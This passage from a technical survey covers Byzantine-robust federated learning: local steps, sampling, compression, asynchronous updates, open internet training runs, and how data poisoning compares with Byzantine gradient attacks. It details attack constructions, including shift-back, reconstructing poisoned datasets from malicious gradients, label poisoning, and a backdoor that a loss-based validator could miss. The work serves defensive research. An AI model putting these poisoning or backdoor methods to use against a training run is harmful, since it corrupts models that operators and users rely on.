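Honest workers' models drift apart during local steps, so their later gradients are computed at different points. Suppose two honest workers both have a gradient of 1 at the server's x, but the first worker's loss has curvature 10 and the second's is linear. With a step size of 0.05, the first worker's gradient halves at every step and averages 0.20 over ten steps, while the second's stays at 1. Without local steps, both would send the same gradient, but with them an attacker can send any average between 0.20 and 1 and look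 honest. Smaller steps reduce the drift, raising the first worker's average to 0.80 with a step size of 0.005 and 0.98 with 0.0005.

Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, gave what they believe is the first non-trivial guarantee for local steps with Byzantine workers. Their server applies iterative filtering, the outlier-removal method mentioned earlier, to each worker's sum of gradients. Fewer than a third of the workers in any round may be Byzantine, and the step size is 1/(8HL). After R rounds, the average squared gradient norm is at most

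16L(F(x₀) − F\*)/R + 49.5Hσ² + 162HG² + (an error from filtering),

where σ² is the variance of a mini-batch gradient and every worker's true gradient lies within G of the average. The filtering error also grows in proportion to H.

According to this bound, local steps only do harm. The first term depends on the number of rounds, not the number of steps per round, while the floor grows in proportion to H. With H = 7, as in their experiment, heterogeneity alone contributes 1,134G², even with no Byzantine workers. The guarantee can also fail, though the probability is tiny if the server samples 10,000 phones. In their experiment, 25 of the 200 workers were Byzantine, and the formula for this probability gives more than 1 after two rounds, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment. Their method still learned MNIST better than Krum, the median and the trimmed mean under the attacks they tried.

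Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved that local steps can instead lower the floor. For a κ-robust rule, they obtain a floor of

165κ(σ²/H + 6G²).

If the steps are small, a worker's model hardly drifts during a round, so the average of its H gradients is about as accurate as a mini-batch H times as large. The theorem limits the workers' step size to 1/(16LH). At that limit, drift adds at most about 0.05G² + 0.003σ² to the bound, and this contribution vanishes as the steps get smaller.

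With σ² = 1 and G² = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 1.06 for one local step, 0.16 for ten and 0.07 for a hundred. More local steps therefore help while gradient noise dominates, but make little difference once σ²/H is well below 6G². Raising H without reducing the step size can do harm. In experiments with 150 workers, Allouah and colleagues raised H from 5 to 35 with a step size proportional to 1/H, and accuracy improved against the stronger attacks.

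However, the theorem doesn't show that local steps are better than a larger mini-batch. If workers compute all H gradients at the server's x and send their average, the floor is the same and there is no drift.

Worker momentum could remove the noise term altogether, but it requires workers to participate regularly, and the server may select a given phone only a few times. Allouah and colleagues leave this problem open.

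### Rounds with a Byzantine majority

Even if few workers are Byzantine overall, a random sample may contain a majority of them, and one such round can undo all previous progress. If 10% of workers are Byzantine and the server picks one worker per round, the chance of avoiding them for 500 rounds is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. Data and Diggavi assume that such rounds don't occur. Allouah and colleagues instead calculate how large the sample must be to make them unlikely. For T rounds and a failure probability of q, a sample of about

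2 ln(4T/q) / ln(1/(4δ(1 − δ)))

workers is enough. For 500 rounds and q = 1%, their exact formula gives 26 workers if 10% of the population is Byzantine, 57 if 20% is, and about 600 if 40% is.

The smallest safe sample gives a very high error floor. In one experiment, 15 of 150 workers were Byzantine and the server sampled 26. To be safe in every round, the aggregation rule had to tolerate 11 Byzantine workers in the sample. The κ proved for the trimmed mean is then about 62, compared with 0.84 if all 150 workers take part. Larger samples reduce κ, but with diminishing returns. With 1,000 workers, 20% of them Byzantine, sampling 186 is enough for an error floor of the best possible order.

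These sample sizes are somewhat conservative. When 30 of 150 workers were Byzantine, the formula required a sample of 57, but training failed only with samples smaller than 30.

### Clipping gradient differences

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that tolerates rounds in which every sampled worker is Byzantine. The server keeps an estimate g of the gradient. In most rounds, each sampled worker computes the gradient of one randomly chosen example at the new point x⁺ and the old point x, and sends the difference. The server shortens any difference longer than 2L‖x⁺ − x‖, combines the differences with a robust rule, and adds the result to g.

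If every example's loss is L-smooth, an honest worker's difference has length at most L‖x⁺ − x‖, so this clipping leaves it unchanged. With L = 10 and a last step of length 0.01, honest differences have length at most 0.1, and clipping limits every difference to length 0.2. Even if all the sampled workers are attackers, they can then change g by only about 0.2, whereas without clipping they could set it to any vector.

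Errors still build up in g, so with a small probability p the server draws a larger sample and replaces g with a robust aggregate of full gradients, which workers compute on all their data. This sample must be large enough for the rule to tolerate all the Byzantine workers that might be in it. If five of 20 workers are Byzantine and the rule tolerates up to 40%, the sample needs at least 13 workers.

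The resulting bound on the squared gradient norm falls like 1/T, down to a floor of order δG²/p. If all workers have the same data, there is no floor. Allouah and colleagues object that p has to be small. A full gradient on m examples takes m times as much computation as a gradient on one example, so keeping the average computation low requires p of about 1/m. With 1,000 examples per worker, the floor is then about 1,000 times the best possible. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) includes a later analysis that doesn't require full gradients.

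Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method against an attack they invented, called shift-back. Byzantine workers behave honestly until they form a majority of a sample, then send the vector that returns the model to its starting point. The test used logistic regression with 20 workers, five of them Byzantine, and sampled four workers each round. Attackers make up at least three of the four in about 3% of rounds, which was enough to keep the model near its starting point. With clipping, training converged to the optimum.

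For neural networks, where this type of variance reduction works poorly, a variant of the method clips the difference between each worker's momentum and the server's last update. On MNIST, none of the tested rules withstood the shift-back attack without clipping, and clipping did no harm under the other attacks. There is no proof for this variant yet. Like centered clipping, it uses the server's last update as a reference point, and the tests did not include the attack that exploits this.

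### Two kinds of compressor

A compressor replaces a vector z by one that takes fewer bits to send. It is unbiased if its output Q(z) equals z on average and, for some number ω,

E‖Q(z) − z‖² ≤ ω‖z‖² for every z.

It is contractive if its output C(z) satisfies, for some θ between 0 and 1,

E‖C(z) − z‖² ≤ (1 − θ)‖z‖² for every z.

If a worker may send only one coordinate of z = (4, 2, 1, 1), an unbiased compressor can pick one uniformly at random and multiply it by 4, which gives (16, 0, 0, 0), (0, 8, 0, 0), (0, 0, 4, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 4). The average of these is z, but the expected squared error is 66, which is 3 times the squared length of z (22), so ω = 3. In general, keeping k of d coordinates this way gives ω = d/k − 1.

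Top-k, the most common contractive compressor, keeps the k largest entries. Here it sends (4, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of only 6. For all vectors, it guarantees θ = k/d, which is 1/4 here. But top-k is biased. If the gradient stayed the same, the worker would never send the last three coordinates.

Random compression makes honest messages differ even when the honest gradients are identical. If all honest workers compute the same exact gradient ∇F(x) and each independently keeps a random 1% of its coordinates, then ω = 99 and the variance of their messages is 99‖∇F(x)‖². With one Byzantine worker among 20, no rule has a κ below 1/18, and even the smallest possible κ allows a squared error of up to 5.5‖∇F(x)‖². An error larger than the gradient can reverse the update, so κ-robustness alone doesn't guarantee progress. With noise and unequal data, the error floor also includes the term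 ωκ(σ² + G²).

Early methods avoided this problem only under restrictive conditions. Data and Diggavi's earlier *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) let workers send k random coordinates and tolerated up to a quarter of the workers being Byzantine. In signSGD, each worker sends only the sign of each gradient coordinate and the server takes a majority vote. This limits each worker's influence but can fail when the noise is skewed. If a coordinate is 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, its mean is 1.2, but most workers vote for the negative sign. BROADCAST (2021) has a proof only for strongly convex losses and very accurate compressors. In *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (2022), Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues calculate that if the loss is 1,000 times more curved in some directions than in others, ω must be below one ten-millionth,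 which allows almost no compression.

### Compressing changes instead of gradients

In the same paper, Gorbunov and colleagues introduced Byz-VR-MARINA, which Malinovsky and colleagues later extended with sampling and clipping. In each round:

1. With probability p, every worker sends its full gradient without compression, and the server aggregates these into a new g.
2. Otherwise, every worker computes the change in a random example's gradient between the old and the new x, compresses it and sends it. The server applies a robust rule to these changes and adds the result to g.
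3. The server moves x by −γg.

An unbiased compressor's error is proportional to the length of the vector it compresses. With ω = 99, the squared error is up to 99 for a gradient of length 1, but only up to about 0.01 for a gradient change of length 0.01. As training settles, the steps and the gradient changes shrink, so there is less compression error to mask an attacker's messages.

Byz-VR-MARINA reduces the gradient norm to ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ for ordinary SGD. However, if workers use one example at a time, its floor is of order δG² times the larger of m and 1 + ω, a factor of at least 100 when workers keep 1% of the coordinates. The method also requires a fixed dataset that each worker can occasionally process in full, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

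### Error feedback

Top-k has a smaller error than random selection, but its bias has to be corrected. EF21, a form of error feedback, corrects this bias by having the worker and the server both keep a copy of hᵢ, the server's current estimate of worker i's vector. The worker compresses the difference between its true vector and hᵢ and sends the result, which both sides add to their copies. If the true vector stays at (4, 2, 1, 1) and hᵢ starts at zero, top-1 sends the 4, then the 2, then each 1, so hᵢ is exact after four rounds.

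Rammal and colleagues' Byz-EF21 (2024) applies a robust rule to these copies, but it needs exact gradients in every round. With stochastic gradients, the true vector keeps changing randomly, so the copy never matches it. Fatkhullin, Tyurin and Richtárik showed in *Momentum Provably Improves Error Feedback!* (2023) that momentum fixes this when all workers are honest. Liu, Li and colleagues extended the idea to Byzantine workers in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024). In their method, Byz-EF21-SGDM, each worker compresses the difference between its momentum and hᵢ. Momentum reduces the gradient noise in the messages and gives the compressor a slowly changing target.

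Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, propose Byz-DM21, in which each worker keeps the usual running average vᵢ of its gradients and a second running average of vᵢ, and compresses the second. They show that for small α the second averaging roughly halves the variance. Halving α in a single average would do the same, and its gradients would be about as old as those in the double average. The advantage of double averaging is that its output changes less from round to round, so less is lost in compression. With α = 0.1, noise changes the double average by about 0.017σ per round, compared with 0.10σ for a single average with the same α and 0.05σ for one with half that α.

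A variant, Byz-VR-DM21, adds the momentum-based variance reduction described earlier, in which workers compute each mini-batch's gradient at both the old and the new x. The table compares the methods with guarantees for nonconvex losses, leaving out constants and lower-order terms. All the methods also assume smoothness and a bound G² on heterogeneity.

| Method | Compressor | Further assumptions | Full gradients | Rounds to reach gradient norm ε | Floor on squared norm |
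|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-VR-MARINA | unbiased | fixed dataset, smooth loss on every example | with probability p | proportional to 1/ε² | κG²/p |
| Byz-EF21 | contractive | no gradient noise | every round | (1 + √κ)/(θε²) | (κ + √κ)G² |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM | contractive | noise variance at most σ² | never | (κ + 1/(n − b))σ²/ε⁴ | κG² |
| Byz-DM21 | contractive | noise variance at most σ² | never | (κ + 1)^(3/2)·σ²/ε⁴ | κG² |
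| Byz-VR-DM21 | contractive | noise variance at most σ², smooth loss on every example | never | (κ + 1)σ/ε³ | κG² |

The three momentum methods have a floor of order κG², the same order as without compression. With the trimmed mean, this order is the best possible. However, the constant for Byz-DM21 is 32, so with four Byzantine workers out of 20, the trimmed mean's proved κ of 2.7 gives a floor of 86G².

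θ is missing from the leading terms for the momentum methods because it affects only terms that matter less as ε gets smaller. Double averaging improves those terms, so its benefit should be greatest in short runs or with strong compression. In long runs, the proved rate for Byz-DM21 is no better than for its predecessor. Li and colleagues say that without attackers their method gets faster as the number of workers grows, but the noise term in their theorem contains the factor 64κ + 7, which stays at 7 when κ is zero.

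The experiments trained a logistic regression with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, sending 10% of the coordinates. The two new methods converged faster than the others under four attacks, while Byz-VR-MARINA was fast but fluctuated. Each method used a compressor that fits its theory, top-k for the new methods and random selection for Byz-VR-MARINA, so part of the difference may come from the compressor.

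Liu and colleagues point out that compression also exposes workers who break the rules by sending dense vectors. This only slows an attacker down, because a Byzantine worker that sends 1% of the entries per round can still set its copy hᵢ to any vector within 100 rounds. The server also needs memory for one full-length copy per worker, and these copies become outdated if workers participate only occasionally.

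### Updates that arrive one at a time

A synchronous server must wait for its slowest worker at every step. An asynchronous server updates the model whenever a gradient arrives, even if the worker computed it on an older version of the model. The server therefore doesn't have the set of n vectors that robust rules compare. Waiting for a majority of workers to reply would make comparison possible again but lose much of the speed.

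The share of workers that are Byzantine also stops being a good measure of an attacker's power when workers send updates at different rates. If nine honest workers each send one update per minute and one Byzantine worker sends 20, the Byzantine worker is 10% of the workers but sends 69% of the updates.

Damaskinos and colleagues introduced Kardam in 2018. When a worker sends a new gradient, the server divides the size of the change in that worker's gradient since its last update by the size of the change in x over the same period. It rejects the gradient if this ratio is high compared with other workers' ratios. A second filter limits how many recently accepted updates can come from a small group of workers, which stops a fast attacker from dominating.

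The ratio test cannot detect a worker that always sends the exact reverse of its gradient, or one that adds the same error every time, because both have the same ratio as an honest worker. Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* that Kardam guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point.

Zeno++, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, gives the server a small trusted dataset. The server computes a gradient v on this dataset, refreshing it only occasionally to save time. It accepts an update g if it estimates that a step along −g would lower the trusted loss by enough. It bases this estimate on the inner product of v and g, minus a penalty for the length of g. Because the server tests each update separately, Zeno++ doesn't need an honest majority. However, the trusted data must represent every worker's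 data, or the server could reject useful updates from an honest worker with unusual data.

Dahan and Levy's (2024) method needs no data on the server and weights each worker by the number of updates it has sent. In a weighted median, a worker with 80 updates counts eight times as much as one with 10, so fast honest workers contribute in proportion to the data they have processed. The honest majority must now be a majority of updates, which means Byzantine workers must send fewer than half of them. In the example with 69%, the guarantee fails unless the server limits how often a worker may send. The proof is for convex losses.

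Another approach, by Yang and Li, collects late gradients in buffers and applies a robust rule once the buffers are full, so the server has to wait again.

Paul and colleagues avoid both waiting and trusted data by limiting what a single message can do. In their method, FAR-SIGN, each worker has a fixed set of directions. For a direction a, an honest worker returns the directional derivative, which is the inner product of a and its stochastic gradient. The server keeps a running average y of the replies for each worker and direction. When a reply arrives, the server moves

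x⁺ = x − α_t · sign(y) · a

and then updates y. A Byzantine worker can reverse the sign but can't make the step longer. Taking the sign of an average also avoids the failure of signSGD with skewed noise. In the example where the gradient is usually −1 but sometimes 10, the average approaches 1.2 and has the correct sign. For this to work, α_t must shrink faster than the rate at which y changes, so that the averages keep up with x.

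The directions must overlap enough for honest workers to outweigh the Byzantine ones. In a two-dimensional example with four workers, one of them Byzantine, the directions are (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (−2, 1). If the gradient is (1, 0), the directional derivatives are 2, 0, 1 and −2. A Byzantine worker can undo at most 2 units of descent, while the other three contribute at least 3. The condition requires the honest workers to have such an advantage for every possible gradient. If every worker covers all d coordinates, the condition reduces to b < n/2.

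For smooth nonconvex losses, x converges to the set of stationary points, and the gradient norm falls at a rate close to T^(−1/4), about the same as for ordinary SGD. The theorem assumes that all honest workers estimate the gradient of the same loss and are equally likely to reply next. If some reply more often, the server can scale down their steps in proportion, which would also limit the effect of an attacker that replies often.

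However, the bound is proportional to the number of workers times the 3/2 power of the number of directions per worker. If each worker covers every coordinate of a million-parameter model, the second factor is a billion.

In simulations on MNIST with nearly equal data and 24% Byzantine workers, FAR-SIGN reached 80% accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, depending on the attack. The fastest robust-aggregation method took 223 to 420 seconds. FAR-SIGN's final accuracy was 89.6% without an attack and 89.0% when attackers sent constant values. These accuracies are low for MNIST, so the test provides little evidence about larger networks.

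### Open training runs on the internet

Large training runs over the internet have used local steps and compression but relied on other checks against sabotage. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. Each site took 100 local steps between messages and sent 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which cut communication by a factor of 400. Only approved providers could join, so the run did not test security.

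Covenant-72B (2026) was more than seven times as large, and anyone could join. Its participants also took many local steps, then sent only the largest entries of their updates, with error feedback for the rest. No theorem in this section covers local steps and compression together. The run's main protection was the validator described earlier, which measured whether a contribution lowered the loss. Like Zeno++, this check uses trusted data and doesn't need an honest majority. But it could miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary text.

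Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Outside machines generated the answers, and validators checked compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations to confirm that the right model had produced the answers. Trusted machines computed the updates, so Prime Intellect accepted no gradients from outside machines. Agora opened more of the training to outside machines, but its model was split across nodes, so there were no complete gradients for a robust rule to compare.

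If the training data are public, participants can also check one another by repeating computations. Gorbunov and colleagues describe a 2021 method, BTARD-SGD, in which C workers do this after each step. For workers with identical data, it needs on the order of

1/ε² + n²δσ²/(Cε²) + σ²/(nε⁴)

rounds. The Byzantine fraction does not appear in the term with 1/ε⁴, which dominates when ε is small. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, ten checkers, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the total is about two million rounds. The corresponding bound for worker momentum is about 11 million, even if the constant c in its rule's error limit is only 1.

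## Faulty workers compared with corrupted examples, 2022–2026

Repeating a worker's computation can show that it computed its gradient correctly, but not that its training examples were genuine. An attacker who would be caught sending arbitrary vectors may still mislabel images or make up data. Four papers between 2022 and 2026 compared such data poisoning with Byzantine attacks. They concluded that the two are equivalent, that defenses against Byzantine workers are already optimal against poisoning, that plain averaging can handle false labels better than robust rules, and that Byzantine workers do more damage than poisoned data. These conclusions are compatible because each holds for a particular kind of attacker and a particular kind of error.

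### Three adversaries

In each round, a Byzantine worker can send any vector, and can choose it after seeing the honest workers' messages. A worker whose chip miscalculates counts as Byzantine because it sends wrong messages even though its training examples are correct.

A worker with a fully poisoned dataset follows the protocol and computes its gradients correctly, but on the loss for examples that an attacker chose. In Boudou and colleagues' definition, the attacker knows the distribution of the honest workers' data but has to fix the poisoned dataset before training starts. The worker's messages still change with the model, but the attacker can't react to what the honest workers send.

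A partly poisoned worker has mostly genuine examples, and the attacker chooses only the rest, before training begins. Every worker may be partly poisoned, for example if they all collected text from websites where someone had planted false pages.

A Byzantine worker can imitate a worker whose dataset is fully poisoned by computing gradients on the same data. Guarantees against Byzantine workers therefore also cover workers with fully poisoned datasets. They don't cover a system in which every worker's dataset is partly poisoned, because they require a majority of workers to have no poisoned data.

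### Ten percent of workers or ten percent of examples

Suppose 20 workers have 100 examples each, and 10% of all the examples are corrupted. At the current parameter x, every genuine example has a gradient of 1 and every corrupted one has a gradient of −9.

If two workers hold all the false examples, 18 workers send a gradient of 1 and the other two send −9. The median and the trimmed mean both return 1, the correct gradient.

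If ten of every worker's 100 examples are corrupted, each worker sends an average gradient of (90 × 1 − 10 × 9)/100 = 0. The server receives 20 identical messages, so every aggregation rule returns 0 and training stops, although the true gradient is 1. The workers therefore have to filter their own examples. If each worker discards the ten lowest and ten highest of its 100 gradients, the remaining 80 average 1.

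### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study personalized federated learning, where each worker i trains its own model θᵢ and all workers share a common model x. In the simplest version, training minimises

Σ [fᵢ(θᵢ) + λ‖x − θᵢ‖²],

where fᵢ is the loss on worker i's data and the second term keeps the personal models close to the common one. Each round, worker i sends 2λ(x − θᵢ), the gradient of the second term with respect to x. The server adds up these gradients and moves x in the opposite direction.

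Suppose a Byzantine worker can bring x to some target by sending gradients that eventually settle at a fixed value g. The 2022 theorem shows that the worker could also bring x as close as it likes to that target by following the protocol on a suitable dataset. The proof builds the dataset in two steps:

1. The attacker looks for a personal model θ that would produce the gradient g when x is at the target. Solving 2λ(x − θ) = g gives θ = x − g/(2λ).
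2. The attacker labels many inputs with the answers that θ would give. A worker that trains on enough of these examples ends up with a personal model close to θ.

For example, let x be a single number and λ = 1. Ten honest workers have so much data that their personal models stay at 0, and the attacker wants x = 1. At x = 1 the honest gradients add up to 20, so the attacker needs g = −20, which gives θ = 11. In linear regression, the attacker would label every input q with 11q. The common model then settles at the average of ten 0s and one 11, which is 1.

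In linear regression, a single false example can be enough for the attack. The example's input has to grow in proportion to the number of workers and its answer in proportion to the square of that number, so a basic outlier check might catch it. Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the attack on MNIST, where the target was a model that classifies 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and so on. It worked with 2,000 false examples against 60,000 honest ones.

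Because of the equivalence, impossibility results for Byzantine workers also apply to poisoning. For example, no algorithm can guarantee that the common model is closer to the average of the honest workers' preferred models than b/(n − b) times the largest distance between any two of those models.

The theorem requires convex losses, a constant step size and data that determine each worker's personal model. Neural networks don't meet the last requirement. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its output, so no dataset can single out one set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore applied their construction only to the last layer of a network. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024), Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi attacked nonconvex networks by starting from a malicious gradient and reconstructing training examples that would produce it.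 In a worst-case scenario, poisoning as little as 1% of the examples reduced a network to random guessing.

Boudou and colleagues point out that the 2022 theorem doesn't cover robust aggregation. When the server sums gradients, the attacker contributes one term, and the false dataset only has to reproduce that term at the end of training. Under Krum or a trimmed mean, a vector's effect depends on how it compares with the others in the same round. The attacker's earlier messages can therefore change which honest vectors the rule keeps, so matching the final gradient isn't enough.

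The theorem covers one version that limits the attacker by replacing the squared distance with λ‖x − θᵢ‖, so that no worker's gradient can be longer than λ. Poisoning and gradient attacks are still equivalent, but both are weaker. The gradient attack that succeeded on MNIST with the squared distance failed in this version.

### Robust methods are optimal against poisoned datasets

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, return to the usual setting with a single model and robust aggregation. They ask whether defending against Byzantine workers is excessive when attackers can only poison data. Their analysis covers smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which means that for some μ > 0,

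‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(x) − F\*) for all x.

Wherever the gradient of such a function is zero, the loss is at its minimum, so the function has no saddle points and every local minimum is global. Some nonconvex functions satisfy this condition, such as x² + 3 sin² x, but a neural network loss with saddle points does not. The condition converts a bound on the squared gradient into a bound on the loss. With μ = 0.1, a squared gradient of 0.01 means that the loss is at most 0.05 above its minimum.

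With b fully poisoned workers, no method based on stochastic gradients can guarantee a loss gap F(x) − F\* smaller than order

(b/n) · G²/μ,

where G² limits the heterogeneity of the honest workers. Worker momentum with a trimmed mean achieves the same order against Byzantine workers, as long as b/n stays below a fixed fraction less than one half. The freedom to send arbitrary vectors therefore raises the best achievable floor by at most a constant factor.

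In the earlier example where the server couldn't tell whether four unusual workers were honest, every message was a correct gradient of a simple quadratic loss. An attacker can therefore create the same ambiguity with false data alone.

The constants allow a larger difference. With two bad workers out of 20, the proved lower bound under poisoning is 0.028G²/μ, and the upper bound for Byzantine workers is 3.8G²/μ. Poisoning could therefore be over 100 times less harmful than Byzantine workers without contradicting either bound.

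The bounds on the number of steps also nearly match. Under poisoning, coming within ε of the floor takes at least on the order of

((1 + b)/n) · σ²/(με) + (L/μ) · log((F(x₀) − F\*)/ε)

steps. The upper bound for Byzantine workers has an extra factor of L/μ in its first term, which Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture to be unavoidable for PL losses. The proof of the lower bound uses honest examples so rare that most workers never draw one during the whole run. If a few workers do, the server can't tell whether they drew a rare example or have false data, even if it keeps a complete record. SafeguardSGD's assumption of bounded noise excludes examples this extreme.

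The floors can also be compared without the PL condition. Boudou and colleagues note that, for smooth nonconvex losses in general, the upper bound of Allouah and colleagues for Byzantine workers matches their lower bound for poisoned data, which is of order (b/n)G² on the squared gradient.

**Scattered false examples.** The 2024 analysis also covers workers with partly poisoned data. If r of each worker's m examples may be false, in addition to b bad workers, the best achievable loss gap is of order

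(b/n) · G²/μ + (r/m) · σ²/μ,

where σ² is now the variance between the gradients of individual examples at one worker. Worker momentum removes the σ² term caused by random mini-batches but not this one, because the false examples stay in the dataset and push in a consistent direction.

The method that achieves this bound uses the trimmed mean twice. Each worker trims the gradients of its own examples, coordinate by coordinate, and the server then trims the workers' results. The worker therefore needs a separate gradient for each of its examples. With 1,000 examples per worker and a million parameters, each worker's gradients take up 4 gigabytes, which makes the method impractical for large networks.

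Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that in practice, corrupting whole workers does more harm than scattering the same number of false examples, because workers' data often differ greatly. But this depends on G² being larger than σ². If an operator shuffles the data and gives each worker 1,000 random examples, G² is only about σ²/1,000, and scattering the false examples does far more harm.

### When only the labels are false

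An attacker who can choose whole examples can produce very long gradients by choosing extreme inputs. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who can change only the labels. One of its examples is the spam filter of a highly secure email system, where malicious users can disturb training by marking spam as legitimate.

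Softmax regression, a simple classifier, shows why this restriction matters. For an example with input vector a, the gradient for class k is (pₖ − yₖ)a, where pₖ is the model's probability for class k, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A false label changes two of the yₖ, so it moves the gradient by √2 times the length of a, whatever the model's parameters are. If inputs have length 1 and one worker in ten has false labels, they move the plain average by at most about 0.14.

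Peng and colleagues generalise this to a bounded-disturbance assumption, under which the gradient of a poisoned worker is within a distance A of ∇F(x) for every x. They prove that the assumption holds for softmax regression with non-negative inputs, such as pixel values. The distance also stayed bounded in their experiments with small neural networks.

If a fraction δ of the workers is poisoned, the plain average of exact gradients then differs from ∇F(x) by at most δA. For smooth nonconvex losses, plain averaging with worker momentum has an error floor of order

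δ²A².

This holds even if most workers are poisoned, since false labels can only do limited damage.

The floor for robust rules depends instead on the honest workers. Let G_max be the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. A robust rule's worst-case error is a multiple of G_max. With 10% of workers poisoned, this multiple can't be below 0.125 for any rule, which corresponds to a floor of about 0.016G_max², compared with 0.01A² for plain averaging. The proved bound for the trimmed mean is much weaker, at 1.27G_max² when nine out of ten workers are honest.

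The better method depends on the relative sizes of A and G_max. If all honest workers have the same data, G_max is zero and only plain averaging has a floor. If each worker has data from a single class, honest gradients differ about as much as false labels can make them differ, so A and G_max are of the same order. Plain averaging is then optimal up to a constant, because no method that treats all workers alike can guarantee a floor below order δ² min(A², G_max²).

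The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned, and compared plain averaging with the trimmed mean, centered clipping, FABA and LFighter. FABA repeatedly discards the vector furthest from the average. LFighter, designed for false labels, groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser groups. The poisoned worker either changed each label c to 9 − c or gave each image the label with the lowest probability under the current model. The second attack adapts during training, so it goes beyond poisoning fixed in advance.

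The results depended on how the researchers divided the data:

- **Random division.** In softmax regression on MNIST, plain averaging was clearly the worst. With neural networks, all the methods did well except centered clipping, which fell behind on CIFAR-10 under the adaptive attack.
- **Moderately unequal data** (a Dirichlet concentration of 1). FABA and LFighter did best in softmax regression. On CIFAR-10 they and plain averaging were the best methods.
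- **One class per worker.** Plain averaging did best in all the tests, though it fell short of its accuracy without an attack. With neural networks, the trimmed mean failed.

When each worker holds only one class, a rule that discards an honest worker's gradient also discards the only correct information about that worker's class, which explains why robust rules do badly. The poisoned worker holds every image of its own class, so no rule could learn that class from the honest workers. This probably accounts for part of the remaining loss of accuracy.

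Plain averaging did best only when data were very unequal. In further tests on MNIST with a small network, it did best at a concentration of 0.01 regardless of how many of the poisoned worker's labels were false, and at 0.03 unless all of them were false.

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training without a server, but notes that label poisoning is far from the worst kind of data poisoning. In softmax regression, multiplying an image's pixel values by 1,000 can make its gradient 1,000 times as long. Plain averaging is therefore reasonable only if the operator can check the inputs and trust the workers to compute correctly.

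### Sensitivity to a single example

Generalization error is the difference between a model's loss on new examples and its training loss. Boudou and colleagues show that Byzantine workers can increase this error more than poisoned data can.

The analysis uses uniform stability. A training method is ε-stable if changing one example in one honest worker's dataset never raises the expected loss on any example by more than ε. The expected generalization error is then at most ε, because a model that barely depends on any one training example can't fit its training examples much better than new ones.

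The main results are for smooth convex losses whose gradients have length at most C. The server uses SMEA, which averages the n − b vectors that vary least. After T steps with m examples per worker, the instability under data poisoning is at most

2γC²T · (b/(n − b) + 1/((n − b)m)),

and in the worst case it reaches this order. Under Byzantine attack, the first term in the brackets grows to at least order √(b/(n − 2b)) if b ≥ n/3. With 15 workers, five of them bad, and 1,000 examples per worker, the second term is only 0.0001. The first is 0.5 for poisoning and 1 for Byzantine workers, leaving out constants.

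Changing one training example can reverse the sign of SMEA's output. If three workers, one of them with poisoned data, send 0, −1 and 0.99, SMEA averages the closest two values, 0 and 0.99, and returns 0.495. If changing one of the first worker's 100 examples makes that worker send −0.01 instead of 0, the closest two values become −0.01 and −1, and SMEA returns −0.505. When the gradients don't depend on the model parameters x, training runs with and without the change move in opposite directions at every step.

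Poisoned data can't do much more than this. Changing one training example can make SMEA replace at most b of the n − b vectors it averages. Each vector has length at most C, so the update changes by at most 2Cb/(n − b), which is C in the example. On a convex loss, small steps along the gradients that both runs share don't move the runs further apart, so the differences add up from step to step without compounding.

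Suppose honest gradients have norm at most C = 1 and five of 15 workers are Byzantine. Five honest workers send 1, the other five send −1, and the Byzantine workers all send 2. The ten values that vary least are the five 1s and the five 2s. SMEA averages these and returns 1.5, which exceeds the bound on honest gradients.

The attackers also watch the honest messages. If one message changes slightly because a single example is different, the attackers switch to an enormous value. SMEA then discards the attackers' messages and averages those of the ten honest workers, which gives about 0. Changing one example has therefore changed the update by 1.5, whereas the limit with poisoned data would be about 1. The construction needs b ≥ n/3 so that the attackers and half of the honest workers can fill all n − b places.

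The ratio between the two kinds of instability is of order

(n − b)/√(b(n − 2b)).

For 15 workers, the ratio is 2 with five bad workers and about 3 with seven. It is higher in larger groups that barely keep an honest majority, reaching about 16 with 499 bad workers out of 1,000. Boudou and colleagues also construct data for which the generalization error is exactly proportional to the instability, so the same ratio applies to generalization error.

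They simulated such a case with 15 workers, one parameter and five training steps. The Byzantine attack caused a larger generalization error than the worst poisoning for every number of bad workers from one to seven. However, they have not proved that the gap is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of the workers are bad.

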